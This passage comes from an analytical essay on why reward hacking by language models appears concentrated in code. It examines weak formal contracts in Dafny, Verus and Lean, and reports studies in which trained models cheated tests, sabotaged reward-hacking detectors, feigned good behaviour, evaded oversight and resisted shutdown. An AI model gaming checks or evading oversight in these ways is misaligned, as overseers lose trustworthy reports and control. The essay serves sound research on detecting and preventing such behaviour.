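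A defender of the explanation can reply that a constant factor may still be a cause. A house can't burn without oxygen, even though oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't. On this view, the explanation is about how models came to cheat at all, not which tasks a finished model will cheat on, since a finished model's rates of cheating depend on much that happened afterwards.

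This reply works against evidence from differences between tests of finished models, but less well against the training experiments. In the paired runs by Helff and colleagues and in the LeetCode comparison, an executable check determined the reward for every model, but only the models whose check had a gap learned to cheat. If executability explained the cheating, both models in each pair should have learned to cheat.

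The defender can fairly point out that the argument includes false passes as its second step, and that the strict checkers had few or none. But then the gap in the checker is what causes reward hacking, and an executable checker matters only because it lets training run long enough for the model to find the gap.

### Rewards from judgement

Reward hacking can also occur without checkability. GPT-4o learned to flatter its users partly because it was rewarded for thumbs-up ratings, and other models learned to exploit learned reward models and model judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, offers an explanation that covers both these cases and code. It argues that alignment training has to reduce what people value to a simpler signal, either a reward model's score or a verifier's pass or fail, and that reward hacking exploits whatever this signal leaves out.

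*The Verification Horizon* even ranks tests above judges in this respect. It rates checkers by whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, how much of the intent they capture, and how well they hold up against a model that is optimising against them. According to the paper, unit tests and model judges are both cheap. Tests are relatively robust but capture little of the intent, while judges capture more but can be exploited as the model gets stronger. Expert reviewers do well on both intent and robustness but are expensive.

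Many reported cases of reward hacking come from code, which is surprising if judges are easier to exploit. A good defense of that claim is that hacking depends on the amount of training as well as the weakness of the checker. A model trained for 10,000 steps against a fairly robust check may hack more than one trained for 400 steps against a fragile check.

This version of the explanation is modest because it no longer depends on anything special about code. It also implies that, as developers train longer against judges, reward hacking should become as common in prose as in code. Judging an answer can now cost about a tenth of a cent, and *Olmo 3* already trains on judged chat alongside code.

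### Cheating that is easier to see

Reward hacking may also already be as common in prose as in code without anyone having noticed. Researchers can run a suspicious program on new inputs, compare the test files with the originals, or search the agent's commands for `git show`. To check a piece of advice, they usually have only another opinion. If they detected 90% of the cheating in code and 30% of the cheating in prose, they would find three times as much in code even if a model cheated equally often in both.

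The best evidence for this objection comes from Wen and colleagues, who chose questions and programs for which the right answer was known, so they could count errors properly in both. Training increased the share of wrong outputs that people approved, by a similar factor for answers and for programs.

But cheating in code isn't always easy to detect. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, language-model monitors caught only 42% to 65% of known cheats. In the comparison of four models, the researchers also built opportunities to cheat into the non-coding tasks and could see whether a model took them, but the relative rise was still larger in coding. Differences in detection probably explain some of the apparent concentration in code, but nobody has good enough figures to say how much.

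### The limiting case of a perfect check

A hypothetical check that never passes a wrong program also tests the explanation. Code would then be as checkable as possible, so the checkability explanation, read simply, would predict the most hacking, but no wrong program could earn a reward.

Machine-checked proofs come closest to this. In Dafny, a language built for the purpose, the programmer writes a contract next to each piece of code. The part marked `requires` is the precondition, which restricts the inputs, and the part marked `ensures` is the postcondition, which restricts the outputs. A solver then tries to prove that the code keeps the contract. Verus does the same for the programming language Rust, and Lean is a more general language for mathematical proofs. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and M the program, a successful proof establishes

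$$\forall x\;\big(P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,M(x))\big)$$

The proof covers every admissible input, including those no tester would have thought of, so it avoids the sampling problem of unit tests. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the tool may reject a correct program when it can't complete the proof.

The contract remains. Here is a sorting function in Dafny:

```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
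  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no item of the output be larger than a later one, but it doesn't require the output to contain the input's items. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no items out of order, so the proof succeeds. GenProg's sorting program exploited the same omission.

Adding `ensures |ys| == |xs|` makes the output as long as the input. The empty list now fails, but a list of zeros of the right length passes. What the contract needs is

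```
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

which requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of integers only one output satisfies both conditions, so no false pass is left as far as the returned value is concerned. The contract still permits a program that takes a week to sort a thousand numbers.

A contract can also fail because no input satisfies its precondition. Every program then satisfies the contract, because nothing can violate it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, relay an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A model was given a false step to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model wrote the statement with x as a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false step became provable.

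### Contracts that allow too much

If a person sets a complete contract in advance, a model has little to exploit. But models increasingly write the contract as well as the program, and several projects in 2025 and 2026 measured how good these contracts are.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines a contract as strong if it permits exactly one output for every admissible input, and weak if it permits more than one output for some input. To show that a contract is weak, the paper's tool alters the program until it finds a version that still passes the proof but gives a different result on some input. Anyone can then rerun both versions and see the difference.

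Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods examined from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its contract, which the benchmark had labelled as strong, requires only that the result is not negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the contract.

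A weak contract can be acceptable. A program that finds a shortest path should be free to return any of several equally short paths, and a task-setter may accept either of the two middle values as a median. A strong contract can also be wrong, if the only output it allows is incorrect. The 85% therefore measures how often a proof leaves the behaviour open. Some of that freedom may be intended, but the ladder shows that much of it can't be.

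Sometimes the contract that a program is checked against is nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier project's method for producing verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had shown, among other things, that these programs were well formed and would terminate, but not that they solved the problem. The model was following the example in the original prompt, which also had no postcondition, rather than cheating.

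Their own system requires every program to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs for one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% for another failed hidden tests. Some of those tests may be wrong, so the figures are an upper bound on the faulty specifications only if the tests can be trusted.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several models and methods write Verus contracts for 762 tasks. Of the 7,081 files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks: that the contract wasn't trivial, that it classified a set of example inputs and outputs correctly, and that Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. One contract, for a task that was to return a shortest list from a collection, fixed the length of the result but didn't require the result to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and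 [3], it would accept [9].

The contracts may be better than the 42.3% suggests, because failing to prove two contracts equivalent doesn't show that they differ. About 24% of the accepted files were defective if we count only those with a concrete counterexample or a proved triviality. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious references and marked 36 as probably defective. When they restored a missing requirement in one of them, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had disagreed with it were then equivalent to it.

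Completely empty contracts were rare, at about 1.5% of the accepted files. Trivial specifications were also rare in *Re:Form* (2025), a project that uses reinforcement learning to train models to write Dafny. Of the 115 failures it examined, 60 had weak specifications, 51 had specifications that Dafny couldn't verify, and 4 had trivial ones. People writing contracts by hand make similar omissions. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a Lean specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers, constrained only the length of the result.

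Most of these faults look like oversights, and the studies contain little evidence that models weaken contracts on purpose. But they mostly measured models that had nothing to gain from doing so. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Wang and colleagues compared two methods using the same model, GPT-4o. AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus 73.4%, but 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts placed no restriction on the output, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. Training that rewarded only acceptance would therefore favour the method that wrote more unrestrictive contracts.

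Proof tools can also have gaps whose use resembles tampering. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes the solver assume a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. The *vericoding* benchmark uses this line as a placeholder for missing code, so a checker has to confirm that a finished answer no longer contains it. Silva and colleagues wrote a separate validator to reject such constructs.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

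Proving something simpler than full correctness can limit the trouble with contracts. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that an automatic procedure turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash. The proofs apply to the machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor, and run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. In the process, Claude found and repaired hundreds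 of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

The proof establishes far more than a fuzz test because it covers every input up to the size limit, rather than only some of them. The specification is also hard to weaken, because a fixed procedure derives it from an existing test and it is much the same for every library. To get an easier theorem, a model would have to change the procedure.

The property is narrow, however, because a library that ignores its input and does nothing also never crashes. This does no harm for an existing library that people use for its other functions. But if a developer rewarded a model only for writing a new library that never crashes, the model's best strategy would be to write one that does nothing. The project went further in one case, where Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format.

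Checking can also fail when code is translated into a formal model for a proof, because the model may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Proving properties of the compiled instructions avoids this problem, because the proof is then about the program that runs.

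Unit tests make code easy to check automatically, but they also let some incorrect code pass. Formal proofs, the limiting case of checkability, separate these two properties because they make code more checkable while leaving fewer false passes. They should reduce reward hacking to the extent that someone other than the code's author fixes a complete contract, meaning a specification of what the code must do. Any remaining reward hacking should occur mostly in the contract, in properties it omits, such as speed, and in the proof tool. If so, the cause would be incomplete checks, which are often executable, rather than checkability itself.

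### Whether hacking stays where a model learned it

Several experiments suggest that reward hacking spreads beyond tasks with executable checks, which also weakens the argument's last step, that hacking appears where those checks are. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning carried cheating beyond the arithmetic game in which the models had learned it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of several tricks, such as the always-equal object and the early exit. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to those tricks. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better behaved than it was, although the training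 had not rewarded any of these behaviors. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

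Researchers call this inoculation prompting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it as moving the trigger for the bad behaviour outside normal use. Cheating against its instructions may teach a model that it is a system that breaks rules, but when the instructions permit cheating, the model learns something about those instructions instead.

The permission apparently has to be in the training prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, to give it the same attitude in advance. It then trained the model on 103 contest problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by exiting early or hardcoding the expected values. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

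*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn wider misbehavior without serious cheating or reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models to imitate over a thousand examples of harmless hacks on small tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also gave some answers unrelated to rewards, such as fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down.

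A later experiment tested whether a model trained on mild reward hacks would also carry out more serious ones. The researchers generated 8,993 scenarios in which a model acts as an autonomous agent and is told in the prompt exactly how a program will calculate its reward. In one, a drone inspecting a burnt warehouse earns a point for every hot spot in its images. It can earn more by lighting a fire with its welding torch, then deleting the torch from its log to avoid a penalty. After GPT-4.1 was trained on about 750 examples in which hacking did only minor harm, its rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78% in scenarios where hacking required serious harm. When the training examples included no oversight, its rate rose from 23% to 50% in scenarios where it had to evade oversight.

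These figures need some caution because all the scenarios have the same structure, and spelling out the reward makes the opportunity to cheat unusually obvious. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant increase in evading oversight. People checked 25 of the hackable scenarios and found that 22 worked as intended, which is good enough for effects of this size. Like *School of Reward Hacks*, the experiment used imitation, so it shows what models learn from examples of cheating but not how gaps in a checker lead to cheating.

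If cheating spreads in this way, where a finished model cheats is weak evidence of where it learned to cheat. A model that games a sales quota may have learned to cheat on unit tests, so some cases of hacking outside code are compatible with the checkability explanation. Spreading doesn't reconcile that explanation with hacking that researchers observed while training against a judge. Likewise, a coding model that cheats may have learned to do so from examples of any kind. The results on prompts also show that two models can train against the same checker, exploit the same gap equally often and still develop different habits.

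### What would separate the explanations

Several of the rival explanations could be true of the same model, but they predict different results when a researcher changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed.

| What mainly causes the hacking | What should change it | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of training that executable checks allow | The number of training steps | Whether code or a judge gives the reward, if the steps and gaps are equal |
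| Incomplete rewards of any kind | The size of the gap and how easily a model can learn to use it | Whether the output is code or prose |
| Outputs that can act on their checker | Isolating the harness | Adding more test inputs to an exposed harness |
| Honest work that rarely passes | Easier tasks or a better starting model | Further training once honest work passes as often as cheating |
| Habits from earlier examples | Removing cheats from the training text | The present checker, as long as it doesn't penalise the habit |
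| Easier detection in code | Equally good detection in both media | Any change to the training |

Some of these predictions have partial support. Limiting the reward for honest solutions made two small models return to cheating sooner, and removing about 1% of cheating examples kept another model from cheating under the same leaky test. These results show that honest pass rates and earlier examples affect cheating, but both experiments used only code or tasks much like it, so neither can show whether code differs from other tasks.

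Testing whether checkability explains where reward hacking appears would require both coding and natural-language tasks, with a measure of correctness that is never used in training. These could be programs with a long hidden test suite and questions about a passage that careful readers have already answered. For each kind of task, one copy of the same model would train against an executable check and another against a model judge. For the questions, the executable check could compare the chosen option with an answer key that contains planted errors, while the judge scores the argument. All four checkers would need to start with the same rate of false passes and one planted weakness each, which the model exploits equally often before this training.

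If cheating then grew faster under both executable checks, in prose as well as code, something about such checks would matter besides the amount of training. If it grew at the same rate in all four runs, the incompleteness of the reward would be the better explanation. If it grew faster only for programs that run in the same process as their tests, that would suggest that access to the tests is the cause. Repeating the runs at 400 and 10,000 steps would measure the effect of training length.

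Yin and colleagues similarly crossed prompts with types of reward, but they measured answer quality rather than hacking. Wen and colleagues measured misleading answers in both code and natural language, using different starting models and rewards for each. Large developers could learn a good deal without a new experiment by comparing the rate of confirmed cheating with the number of training steps for every kind of reward they already use.
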